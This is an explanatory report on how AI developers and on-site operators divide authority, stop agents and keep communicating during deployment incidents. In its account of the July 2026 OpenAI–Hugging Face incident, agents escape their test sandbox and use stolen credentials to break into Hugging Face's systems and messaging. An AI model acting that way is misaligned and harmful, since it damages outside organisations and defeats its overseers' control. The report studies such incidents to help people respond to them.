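# Communication between remote developers and on-site operators during AI deployment incidents

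## Who is involved, and what each side can see and do

An AI deployment incident occurs when an AI system in use causes harm or acts outside its authorised limits, and people must respond. The operators who run the system see the consequences, but the developers who understand the model usually work somewhere else, often for another company.

A hypothetical wholesaler uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself using other software, to read customers' emails and correct their delivery addresses. On a Tuesday morning, the agent starts to overwrite credit limits as well. The clerk who supervises it sees the wrong figures, and she can switch the agent off and restore the old ones. She cannot find out whether the model behind the agent has changed since Monday, when it worked properly. Only the company that built the model can tell her, and nobody there has noticed anything,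 because the wholesaler's traffic looks to them like any other customer's.

### The parties, and the line in EU law

The developer is the company that built the model or system and can change, restrict or withdraw it. The wholesaler is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. A developer that runs its own agents is also their deployer. The clerk is the on-site operator, a person who runs or supervises the system where it acts, whether on a warehouse floor or in a company's computer systems. An engineer at the developer who helps her from a distance is a remote expert. An outside evaluator is a person or body independent of both companies who examines how the system behaved.

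The European Union's AI Act draws its own line between the two companies, and the European Commission's *Article 3* gives the wording. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, other than for private purposes. (The Act also has the word "operator", but there it covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors alike, and has nothing to do with the clerk.)

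"Provider" is close in meaning to "developer", but it depends on whose name the system carries. If the wholesaler had paid a contractor to build the agent around a bought model and then put it into service under its own name, the wholesaler could be both the agent's provider and its deployer, yet still have no way of knowing whether the model had changed. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) singles out the question of how involved a company must be to count as a provider when it outsources the work, and says this needs careful analysis. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

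The roles can also change after the sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system (a category that includes many uses in employment, education and critical infrastructure) if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate, which since an amendment of July 2026 explicitly includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. These rules are meant for legal compliance, but a deployer would want much the same documents during an incident. It will have to wait for them, since Arthur Cox, a law firm, gives 2 December 2027 as the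 new deadline for high-risk duties in the fields above.

The deployer of an AI system seems harder to identify from outside than the provider. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applied the Act's definitions to 9,001 recorded incidents, using two language models to code them. On a sample that both models coded, their agreement on who had provided the system ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Their agreement on who had deployed it ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. The gap is modest and concerns public records, but an outsider who wants to warn the right company may have the same difficulty.

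### Four arrangements

What each side can see depends mostly on where the model runs and who controls the machine. The wholesaler's agent belongs in the second row of the table below.

| Arrangement | What the on-site side sees | What the remote side sees | What each can change or stop | What each must ask the other for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reached over the developer's interface | Its own requests, the answers, and what its software did with them | Servers, model versions, error rates; customers' conversations only within privacy limits | Deployer: its instructions, its tools, whether to send requests at all. Developer: the model, its safeguards, the customer's access | Deployer: whether the model or its settings changed; an exception to a safeguard. Developer: failing examples, with times |
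| Agent inside a customer's systems | The damaged records, the accounts the agent used, its permissions | Calls to the model, product versions, default settings; seldom the damage | Deployer: the agent's credentials and tools, the restoring of records. Developer: the model, the defaults, the built-in instructions | Deployer: what changed in the product, and whether other customers report the same. Developer: the record of the task, and the data before and after |
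| Disconnected or customer-owned machine | Everything the machine records | Nothing, unless the deployer sends it | Deployer: the machine, its network, the version in use. Developer: only later versions | Deployer: an explanation of the behaviour, a corrected version. Developer: logs, or entry for its staff |
| Robotaxi with remote staff | The vehicle, the road, anyone hurt | Camera and sensor feeds, the vehicle's reported status, while the connection holds | People at the scene: the space around the vehicle, and any physical stop it has. Remote staff: instructions to the vehicle; the company can withdraw the fleet | People at the scene: confirmation that the vehicle will stay still. Remote staff: what the cameras miss |

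A developer sees less than its customers may suppose, even over its own interface. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's serving systems that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and early September 2025. Privacy controls limited when engineers could look at users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, which kept engineers from seeing the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. Anthropic also offers Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds, which puts a third company between some customers and the developer. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms.

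Customers cannot lift the developer's safeguards. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, tried to use leading AI models to analyse an intrusion into its own systems. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the models' safeguards blocked work on malware and incident analysis, so the company switched to GLM, a family of models with openly available weights. A deployer that expects to need AI help with such work has to arrange an exception with the developer beforehand or keep a model that it can run itself.

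The plainest statement about disconnected machines comes from a lawsuit. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic told a US appeals court that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and no technical ability or "kill switch" to stop them. Newsday's account of the same filing ties the claim to classified military networks. Anthropic had good reason to put the point strongly, since the government had designated it a supply chain risk and it was arguing that it could not interfere. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a different arrangement with the same customer, in which the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI keeps its own safety systems working, and OpenAI staff with security clearance stay involved. Both are the companies' own accounts, but they suggest that the contract settles, long before an incident,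 much of what a developer will be able to see.

The company that built a robotaxi's driving system often runs the fleet too, so the developer is also the deployer. But its remote staff may have no colleague at the scene of an incident, so passengers, police officers or firefighters end up doing part of the on-site operator's work, perhaps without ever having handled such a vehicle. Companies differ in how far remote staff can control the car or only advise its software. If the connection is lost, remote staff can no longer see the scene or influence the car.

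Experts think response plans fitted to such differences still need to be developed. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society. They ranked incident-response playbooks suited to AI supply chains and deployment models third for cost-effectiveness among AI security priorities. The ranking is expert opinion, and some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for firms selling AI security services.

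### Why AI incidents strain the division

Companies have long shared responsibility for ordinary software. AI makes this harder, partly because the same input can give different outputs. A language model typically picks each next word at random from a set of likely ones, so a clerk who feeds Tuesday's email to the agent again and gets the right result learns little. One of Anthropic's 2025 faults sent requests to the wrong servers, and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. Even if requests had been independent, an engineer would have had to repeat one about 87 times for a 50% chance of seeing the fault, and about 370 times for a 95% chance. In fact, a user whose request had gone to a wrong server tended to stay on it, so some customers had persistent trouble while others had none, and Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to tell from normal user feedback.

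The system may also change without the operator's knowledge, even when the model does not. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 about its coding agent and related products to three changes, none of which touched the underlying model. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, which it explained in a notice inside the product. On March 26 it shipped a cost-saving change with a bug that, once a session had been idle for an hour, discarded the agent's earlier reasoning at every turn, so the agent remembered less and less of why it was doing what it did. On April 16 it added a built-in instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code. An operator who asked only whether the model had changed could have been misled by a truthful "no", so the question also has to cover versions, default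 settings and built-in instructions.

The wholesaler's trouble could come from a new model version or from the instructions, whether written by the developer or the wholesaler. It could also come from the tools, if the supplier of the customer database has renamed a field and an address now appears where a credit limit should be, or from the data, if an email contains text that the agent took for an order. The developer holds the evidence on the model, the wholesaler holds the emails, and the rest is scattered. Even having all the code does not guarantee an answer. Anthropic's March 26 bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and the company needed more than a week to confirm the root cause. It credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the diagnosis possible.

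The last difficulty is speed. By the time a team investigates, an AI system may already have made thousands of decisions, the Gartner analyst Craig Porter warned at a 2026 conference covered in TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*. His figure is a warning, not a measurement, but it is plausible, since an agent that alters one record every two seconds alters 900 during a half-hour call. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows OpenAI's agents going from running code in a single worker process to administrator-level access across several computing clusters in under 13 hours. The two companies could have talked in that time if both had known they needed to, but OpenAI didn't link the intrusion to its agents until a week after it ended. The wholesaler's clerk is better placed because she can see the damage, but she too has to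 be able to stop the agent before anyone can tell her why it went wrong.

### Perceiving, understanding, projecting

In 1995 the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them, into three levels. The first is perceiving the relevant facts, the second is understanding what they mean together for the person's goals, and the third is projecting what will happen next. Each level depends on the one before, so someone who misses a fact at the first level can also misunderstand the situation and mispredict what follows. Endsley's model is older than AI agents and grew largely out of work on aviation, but it fits what happened at the wholesaler on Tuesday well.

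Suppose the developer moved its customers to a new model version at 6:00 that morning. From 8:40, the clerk sees wrong credit limits. Not knowing about the new version, she reasonably blames her Monday edit to the agent's instructions and expects undoing it to fix the problem, but the errors resume when she restarts the agent. The developer's engineer sees that the release went through with normal error rates and, having received no complaints, reasonably expects a quiet day.

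Once they share what they know, they have good reason to suspect the new version, though the timing alone does not prove that it caused the problem. Their forecasts also improve, because the clerk knows that at noon the order system will block every customer over the limit, and the engineer knows how many other companies received the same version.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

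In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models, with some safeguards deliberately switched off, when agents running on them escaped the isolated test environment and reached the internet. Between July 11 and July 13 the agents used exposed credentials and software flaws to break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, looking for solutions to their test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and on July 16 published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. On July 19 OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its own infrastructure. On July 20 it linked that activity to the intrusion at Hugging Face, informed Hugging Face and began containment. It disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

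The incident happened during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, which was both developer and deployer. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and Hugging Face had no say over the agents. The case is therefore weak evidence about how a developer and a paying customer should divide authority, or about how released products behave. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe, but this is its own judgement.

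Remote developers and on-site operators face the same difficulty in combining evidence across two organisations as OpenAI and Hugging Face did. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in its own response. Early signs are also difficult to interpret, as they were in that incident. On June 27, a monitoring tool had flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

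## Agreeing who leads and who may stop the system

The wholesaler's clerk has a switch that turns off the agent, but she may not know whether she is allowed to use it, or whether the developer's engineer can order her to turn the agent back on. The two companies need to settle both points before an incident. Emergency services have a long-established method for deciding who leads, and software companies have adapted it.

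### The Incident Command System

Firefighters set up the Incident Command System in 1968 to manage wildfires, according to Google's *Incident Response*. One person, the incident commander, directs the whole response. *NIMS Basic* (2006), from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), sets out the full version for American emergency services. In that version, the chiefs of four sections (operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration) normally report to the commander.

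Google uses only three roles. The commander coordinates and delegates the work. The operations lead tries to repair the fault or limit its effects, while the communications lead updates responders and everyone else and answers enquiries. The commander holds any role that nobody else has taken, and Atlassian's *Incident response roles and responsibilities* gives the same rule. An engineer working alone at night therefore holds all three roles and hands them over as colleagues arrive.

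Command can change hands during an incident. FEMA's *Transfer of Command Procedures* calls for a complete briefing, face to face if possible, and everyone involved should learn when the change takes effect. According to *Transfer of Command*, a set of training slides, a better-qualified person who joins may assume command under the agency's guidelines, leave the current commander in charge and monitor how it goes, or ask for a more qualified commander. In an AI incident, the developer's engineer will usually know the model better than anyone at the deployer. Without a rule about who leads, people on a call may start taking instructions from her although nobody has put her in charge.

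In one incident at Google, customers in Europe could not create new computing clusters on Google Kubernetes Engine, a cloud service. The London engineer on call declared an incident at 7:06 a.m. Pacific time and became its commander by default. Two hours later a dozen people were in the chat channel, the first responders had been investigating separately, and nobody had found the cause. She handed command to a more experienced colleague in Seattle, ahead of the regular 10 a.m. changeover. He made her operations lead and appointed a communications lead, who called for more experts. One of them noticed a component that was not starting. The outage lasted 6 hours and 40 minutes. In its review, Google criticised the late start of a formal structure and estimated that rolling the software back to a known good state would have ended the problem by 10 a.m., about two hours sooner.

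Google says that its incidents end sooner when someone manages them formally, but it gives no figures, and the responders in this case all worked for one company. At one point they suspected a corrupted file at Docker, an outside supplier, and one of their two options was for someone at Docker to fix it quickly. No commander at Google could order that. (The bad copy turned out to be in Google's own storage.)

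### Where the commander should sit

Under FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic*, the organisation with primary responsibility for an incident sets up command, naming either one commander or a unified command in which several organisations lead together. In an AI incident, it can be hard to say who has primary responsibility because the damage may be at the deployer and the fault at the developer. In the first hour, probably nobody knows where the fault is.

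For most incidents, the best default is a single commander at the deployer. The deployer sees the damage, controls what the agent can reach, and knows which work its staff can do by hand for a day. When the agent runs on a disconnected machine, there is hardly an alternative. But the commander cannot give orders to the developer's staff, so the contract must specify how soon one of the developer's experts will answer and what that expert must disclose.

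A single commander at the developer makes sense when the same fault reaches many customers and only the developer can repair it, as with Anthropic's serving faults of 2025. If each customer had appointed its own commander, each would have seen a few odd answers and none could have fixed the cause. But a developer's commander sees little of the damage and has an interest in keeping the product running, so each deployer still needs someone in charge of its own records and premises.

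Customers should also ask who the developer's commander would be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' safety frameworks on, among other things, how clearly they identify who owns each risk. Nine scored 25% or less. The companies may well have internal rosters that these documents leave out, but customers need to see a roster to know whom to call.

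Joint command, with one lead from each company, suits incidents that neither company can contain alone or in which one company's fix harms the other. Suppose the developer could fix the wholesaler's credit limits by withdrawing the new model version, but that version also closes a security hole for everyone else. The wholesaler's lead knows how much harm another hour of wrong limits would do, and the developer's lead knows how much harm reopening the hole would do, so neither should decide without the other's estimate. Joint command can delay action, because two leads of equal standing can argue while the agent keeps working. They should therefore agree in advance that, if they deadlock, either lead may stop whatever their own company controls, neither can make the other keep it running, and restarting requires both to agree.

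Command can also change form during an incident. FEMA's *Transfer of Command (Continued)* provides for the first commander to stay on as a member of a unified command. The wholesaler could begin with its own commander and move to joint command once a second customer reports the same fault. After the wholesaler has restored its records, the developer could take sole charge of the remaining repair. Whoever leads should announce each change and record the time. No published work seems to compare these arrangements across AI incidents, so the advice here rests on emergency practice and on who controls what.

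### A matrix for two companies

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) comes from an industry project under the standards body OASIS. It tells organisations to define roles, authorities and decision thresholds before an incident, and offers a sample matrix with four roles: incident commander, AI engineer, legal and compliance, and communications. For each of five activities, the matrix shows who does the work, who is accountable, who is consulted and who is informed. When a model is taken offline, for example, the AI engineer does the work, the incident commander is accountable, legal and compliance are consulted, and communications staff are informed.

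These roles all belong to one organisation. The wholesaler could not use the row about taking a model offline, because its engineers have no access to the model. The framework has only one paragraph on how responsibilities are divided between companies. Providers are responsible for the model's robustness and safety alignment, the servers it runs on and standard guardrails. Consumers manage prompts and context, filtering within the application, compliance monitoring and incident detection. The framework does not assign the decisions to stop and restart to either group. It also counts the model's developer, the agent's developer and the company hosting the interface as "providers", and in an incident these could be three companies, each waiting for the others to act.

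The framework invites readers to tailor its matrix. The version below is tailored to the wholesaler and its developer, with two people on each side.

| Decision | On-site operator | Deployer's lead | Remote expert | Developer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring an incident | May declare | May declare; takes command at first | May declare | May declare; names a contact at once |
| Cutting the agent's access | Decides and acts without asking | Answers for the decision; tells the developer | Advises, if reachable | May cut the model off from its side, and tells the deployer |
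| Withdrawing a model version | Supplies failing examples | Gives a view first, if time allows; may refuse the version for its own use | Carries it out | Decides |
| Preserving evidence | Copies logs and damaged data before any repair | Decides on the deployer's records | Copies the records of model calls | Decides on the developer's records |
| Approving restart | Restarts and watches | Decides, once the developer agrees | Confirms version, settings and test results | Must agree if the cause lay on its side or is still unknown |

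Anyone may declare an incident because a false alarm usually leads to little more than an unnecessary phone call. Cutting an agent's access is more complicated because there is no single off switch. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone can halt an agent. The deployer typically controls the agent's interfaces to tools, and either the deployer or a cloud company controls the server that runs the agent's program. The model's provider controls the model and its servers. Chip makers or regulators control the processors, and the data centre or power utility controls the electricity.

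Each of these halts is partial. If the wholesaler blocks one tool, the program may retry or find another route. If the developer stops the model from answering, the program keeps running, and instructions it has already issued may still go through. The clerk should therefore revoke the credentials that let the agent into the customer database, and the two companies should then confirm to each other what has stopped. As Perez reads the EU's AI Act, a deployer with reason to think that a high-risk system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform others, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

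Both sides also must know that an order is genuine. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. People can fall for the same trick, so each company should keep a list of the other's authorised staff and call back on a known number before acting on an instruction to restart or delete.

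The developer decides whether to withdraw a version, because withdrawal affects every customer. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and it did not redeploy the public one globally until July 1. The order was about national security, not a malfunction, but it illustrates that a developer may be unable to withdraw a model from only some users. A deployer should negotiate for a narrower control, such as the right to go back to the previous version on its own.

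The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment, but a clerk who watches credit limits change every two seconds can't wait for that. If she revokes the credentials, the changes stop and the logs remain intact, whereas cutting the power may corrupt or destroy them. Some containment steps in the Coalition's framework, such as resetting an agent's memory or purging its conversation history, would also erase evidence, so they should wait until someone has made the copies.

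Both companies need to agree to a restart because a plausible diagnosis can be wrong. In May 2017 a Google developer noticed that the Google Home speaker was fetching data far too often and halted a software release that had reached 25% of devices. The team blamed a known bug, raised the server's limit and resumed the release. The bug explained only part of the traffic, and when the release reached every device on a Saturday in June, half of users' requests failed. Aviation regulators ask for more proof. The US authority grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 and lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections that every aircraft needed before it flew again. The wholesaler can restart much sooner than that, but it could first ask for repeated trial runs on copies of Tuesday's emails, since one clean run proves little about a model whose answers vary.

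### Fukushima and the case for local authority

The matrix lets the clerk act without asking. The best-known argument for this freedom comes from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in March 2011, when plant superintendent Masao Yoshida kept cooling water flowing against his company's instruction.

On March 12 the fresh water for cooling reactor 1 was running out. Seawater could leave the reactor inoperable, but *The Decision to Inject Seawater*, by the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), describes it as the only conceivable choice left. According to TEPCO's chronology, plant manager Yoshida ordered the switch at about 14:54, and an explosion at 15:36 damaged the hoses. Seawater began to flow at 19:04, according to *Nuke plant manager ignores bosses, pumps in seawater after order to halt*. At 19:25 a TEPCO official at the prime minister's office intervened, and the company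 decided to suspend the injection. Yoshida told his workers to disregard the stop order he was about to give, as The Japan Times' *Disregard Tepco order, boss told plant workers* (2011) reports from government and company sources, and the pumping continued after he gave it.

Some people criticised Yoshida for acting alone, and others said he kept the crisis from getting worse. Nobody can know how the accident would have gone with the pumps off, so the outcome doesn't prove a general rule. Simple ignorance at headquarters doesn't explain why the company tried to stop the only cooling available, because the communication link with the site worked. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, describes how control-room teams telephoned their readings to the site's emergency centre, where a leader announced them over a microphone and headquarters listened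 by teleconference.

Because Yoshida kept his refusal secret, TEPCO wrongly believed and said for about ten weeks that the pumping had paused. It learned otherwise when it questioned him in late May. If he had refused openly, the water would have kept flowing and headquarters would have known it. A deployer should therefore write the right to refuse into its agreement with the developer, along with a duty to announce any refusal at once.

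Yoshida wanted to keep something running, while most operators of AI systems will want to stop something. In both cases, the person on site may put the system in its safe state, or keep it there, against a remote instruction. The reactor's safe state required flowing water. The wholesaler's agent is in its safe state when it has no access to customer records, so the clerk gains no right to keep using a version that the developer has withdrawn.

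After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant, California adopted a compromise for its oil refineries. Perez explains that any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. At the wholesaler, a warehouse worker who notices a strange delivery address could ask for a stop, and the clerk who supervises the agent could order it.

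Permission to stop a system is useless without a working way to stop it. Perez examined 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms and found that in 972 nothing stopped the system. In 340 of these, a stop was available and nobody used it. In 35 cases, an agentic system could have had a stop but lacked one, and in 30 of them the technical means were missing. Only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles or robots. All these numbers are rough, because two language models coded the incidents and agreed only about 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez then resolved their differences.

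### What the operator on site cannot see

The clerk sees the damage at her own company. The developer may know that forty other customers received the same version, and stopping her agent doesn't protect them. If she repairs her records without reporting the problem, those customers miss a warning. This is a good reason to require her to report every stop, but not a good reason to take away her ability to stop the agent.

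A more serious objection is that stopping can also cause harm. In July 2013 a train loaded with crude oil stood overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Its engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. This was the correct way to deal with the fire, but it also cut the air supply to the brakes. They lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

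Other operations can depend on an AI agent in the same way. The wholesaler's agent, for example, might also release orders for refrigerated goods, which would spoil on the loading dock if the agent stopped. Even when nothing else depends on it, an agent that stops halfway through its work leaves scheduled tasks and sent messages that somebody has to resolve one by one. Before the agent goes into use, the deployer can list what else will stop working when it stops and give the operator one tested way to stop it.

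For office agents like the wholesaler's, it is usually better to let the person on site pause the system, because a pause usually does little harm and is easy to reverse, while the damage grows by the minute. Where an AI system controls machinery or a chemical process, the operator should act alone only to carry out a prepared sequence, such as handing control to conventional equipment. An expert should be involved before anyone shuts the process down.

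### When the link is lost

During an incident, the operator can lose contact with the agent or with the developer, and these two failures need different rules.

The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, required a driver who ran over a detonator (a small explosive charge on the rail) to stop and, if no further signal followed, to treat its absence as a danger signal. Many industrial plants work on the same principle, so a loss of power or signal moves the process towards its safe state. For an agent, the equivalent is a credential that expires unless the operator's console keeps renewing it.

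How long the credential should last depends on how much damage the deployer can repair. If the deployer can correct N records and the agent changes r records per second, the credential should last no more than N/r seconds. Suppose the wholesaler's staff can check and correct 150 records in an afternoon. If the agent changes one record every two seconds, r is 0.5 and the limit is 300 seconds, or five minutes. For payments that nobody can reverse, N is close to zero, so the agent shouldn't make them without a connected supervisor.

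The parties need to agree what the clerk may do alone if the developer doesn't answer. Regulation gives little help with this. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in seven, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to come to a halt "in a safe state" but doesn't define that state. The contract therefore has to set the time limits. The limits below are illustrative and fit the wholesaler, whose order system will block customers at noon.

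| Minutes without a human answer | What the operator may do alone | State of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Revoke the agent's credentials | No access to customer records; new requests wait in a queue |
| 5 | Try the backup channel; copy the logs, then stop the agent's program | Agent off; staff correct addresses by hand |
| 15 | Copy the damaged records, then restore the credit limits | Correct limits in place well before noon |
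| Any length of time | Never restart the agent, erase its memory or logs, or remove a safeguard | Agent stays off until both leads agree |

The waits apply only to steps where a mistake could leave work unfinished or destroy evidence. An automatic reply shouldn't count as a response, but a person who can't help yet should still reply to say so. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but the passengers saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

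Other arrangements need other fallback states. A robotaxi should stop clear of traffic if it can, and stay still until the company and the people around it agree that it may move. On a disconnected machine, the developer is always out of reach, so the operator needs full authority from the first day and an earlier version of the system stored on site to restore.

### Rehearsing the division of authority

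People often fail to use a stop they are allowed to use. Perez cites aviation research which found that only about 3% of unstable landing approaches end in the go-around that the rules require. He also describes how a man became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents can't prove that the campaign made the difference, but reminding people takes little effort.

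Companies practise in several ways. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends talking through an imagined incident every quarter, as well as running hands-on technical drills and simulations for the whole team. Google stages controlled emergencies that don't affect customers, builds scenarios from past failures, and sometimes treats a minor problem as a major one for practice. PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, breaks parts of its own systems every week with a trainee as commander. Its staff also play *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, a game in which one player sees a bomb and the others have the manual for defusing it. The players are in nearly the same position as the clerk and the developer's engineer.

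More sources recommend exercises than publish results from them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA held two AI tabletop exercises with companies in 2024 and drew on them for a playbook in January 2025. The playbook is mainly about voluntary information sharing between companies and government, so it doesn't establish how quickly a developer and a customer can cut off an agent together. Among the developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, NVIDIA stood out for committing to regular safety drills, but this commitment provides no evidence of how well drills work. The coalition's framework reports no results either, so the case for exercises rests mainly on what software companies say about their own experience.

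A useful exercise for the wholesaler would involve both companies and give each only the information it would have in a real incident. The organisers put wrong credit limits into a test copy of the customer database and leave the clerk to notice them. The developer's engineer sees normal error rates and, some minutes later, gets a phone call. Halfway through, the organisers cut the line between the companies to see whether the clerk follows the lost-link rule. Near the end, someone posing as a senior engineer at the developer calls the clerk and asks her to restart the agent.

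The most informative measurement is the time from the first wrong record to when the agent can no longer write to the database. The organisers should also record how many changes go through after the stop and how long the clerk takes to reach someone at the developer with the authority to withdraw a version. They can ask every participant, separately and without warning, who is in command, and count the different names given. Afterwards they should check whether the logs survived and whether anyone restarted the agent without both approvals. One run should contain no fault, because an operator who has practised only with faults may learn to stop the agent at every odd-looking record.

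## Setting up communication channels that keep working

The lost-link rules limit the damage when the developer doesn't answer, but it is better to keep the developer reachable. A channel between two companies may depend on the system that has broken, be compromised by an intruder, be overloaded, or deliver messages late or not at all. A second phone line helps when the first goes dead but not when the help desk is overloaded, so the wholesaler and its developer have to prepare for each kind of failure separately.

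### When the link fails along with the system

Early on July 8, 2022, staff at Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company, deleted a filter while upgrading its network. The filter had limited how much routing data reached the core routers, which direct the company's traffic. Without it the routers crashed within minutes, and more than 12 million customers lost service, most of them for about a day.

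Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecommunications regulator, describes how Rogers' incident managers relied on the company's own phones and internet, so they could not communicate effectively in the first hours of the outage. The network that engineers used to inspect equipment remotely also ran through the failed core, so Rogers had to send people to the routers in person. It also sent SIM cards from rival carriers to its remote sites so that staff there could make calls. Rogers needed about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because of the lost links and partly because it had made several changes that night and its engineers found it hard to decide which one to undo.

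People outside Rogers also waited for information. Rogers took 3 hours and 56 minutes to tell 911 call-routing companies that its customers could not get through. Pelmorex, which distributes official emergency alerts, heard about the outage from the media and contacted Rogers itself. Rogers' business division could not reach its customers directly, but some employees with service from another carrier managed to post an automatic reply.

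Rogers later built a separate network for managing its equipment, bought backup links from other companies for its operations centre, and gave everyone on its incident teams a backup phone service. The CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball (Rogers Communications Canada Inc.)* (2024) records that Rogers confirmed it had put all the recommended measures in place.

A deployer can make the same mistake with AI. Suppose the wholesaler's staff use an assistant that summarises alerts during incidents, and it runs on the same model as the agent. If the developer's servers go down, the staff lose both. If a new model version is merely unreliable, the assistant keeps producing summaries and nobody knows which to trust. The developer's support page has the same weakness if a chatbot built on the model answers first. incident.io, which sells incident-response software, is advertising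 a webinar on this problem for October 14, 2026, *How do you respond when your AI tooling and models fail?* The company argues that most engineering teams depend on AI models without planning for their failure. The advertisement offers no incident data, but any company can check its own dependencies in an afternoon. The wholesaler should keep the emergency numbers and first steps on paper, and ask the developer for a phone number that a person answers.

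The usual remedy is a second channel, but it helps less if both channels can fail for the same reason. Suppose each channel works 99% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose a tenth of each channel's downtime comes from failures that hit both, perhaps because they use the same office internet connection. These shared failures take down both channels 0.1% of the time, and the remaining failures coincide by chance another 0.9% × 0.9% ≈ 0.008% of the time. Both channels are then down about 0.11% of the time, or about nine and a half hours a year.

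Adding a third channel with the same shared weakness would reduce that time by only about 40 minutes. Lowering the fraction of failures that are shared, which reliability engineers call the beta factor, from a tenth to a twentieth would cut it by more than four hours. All these figures are yearly averages, and they overstate how reliable the channels are during an incident, when a shared cause is most likely to be present.

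The wholesaler can find most of the weaknesses its channels share by listing what each one needs to work. The list might look like this.

| Channel | What it needs | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chat workspace shared with the developer | Office internet, company sign-in, the chat supplier | Internet outage; stolen employee account |
| Office telephones that run over the internet | Office internet, mains power | The same internet outage; a power cut |
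| Mobile phones from a different carrier | That carrier, charged batteries | Regional carrier outage; a citywide emergency |
| Developer's support chatbot | The developer's model and servers | The AI incident itself |

The chat workspace and the office telephones are likely to fail together, so the wholesaler would do better to pair either of them with the mobile phones. It would also do well to test the mobile phones inside the warehouse, where reception may be poor.

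### When an intruder is on the channel

Separate suppliers don't help if an intruder can read the messages. During the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI's agents collected credentials for the enterprise messaging platform that Hugging Face's staff use to talk to one another. OpenAI reports that its unreleased research model also gained access to the platform. The agents also used stolen credentials to enrol an outside machine in Hugging Face's virtual private network, which is meant to admit only the company's people and devices. From then on, a connection from inside that network was poor evidence that the user was an employee.

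With that kind of access, an intruder could read the responders' plans, learn which accounts they were about to close, and write to them under a colleague's name. An AI agent could cause trouble this way without any hostile purpose, just by using what it reads to complete its task.

The wholesaler has a smaller version of the problem because its agent reads customers' emails. If the clerk and the developer's engineer discussed the fault through the same mailbox, the agent could mistake something they wrote for an order, and their test messages would be mixed in with the emails they were trying to investigate.

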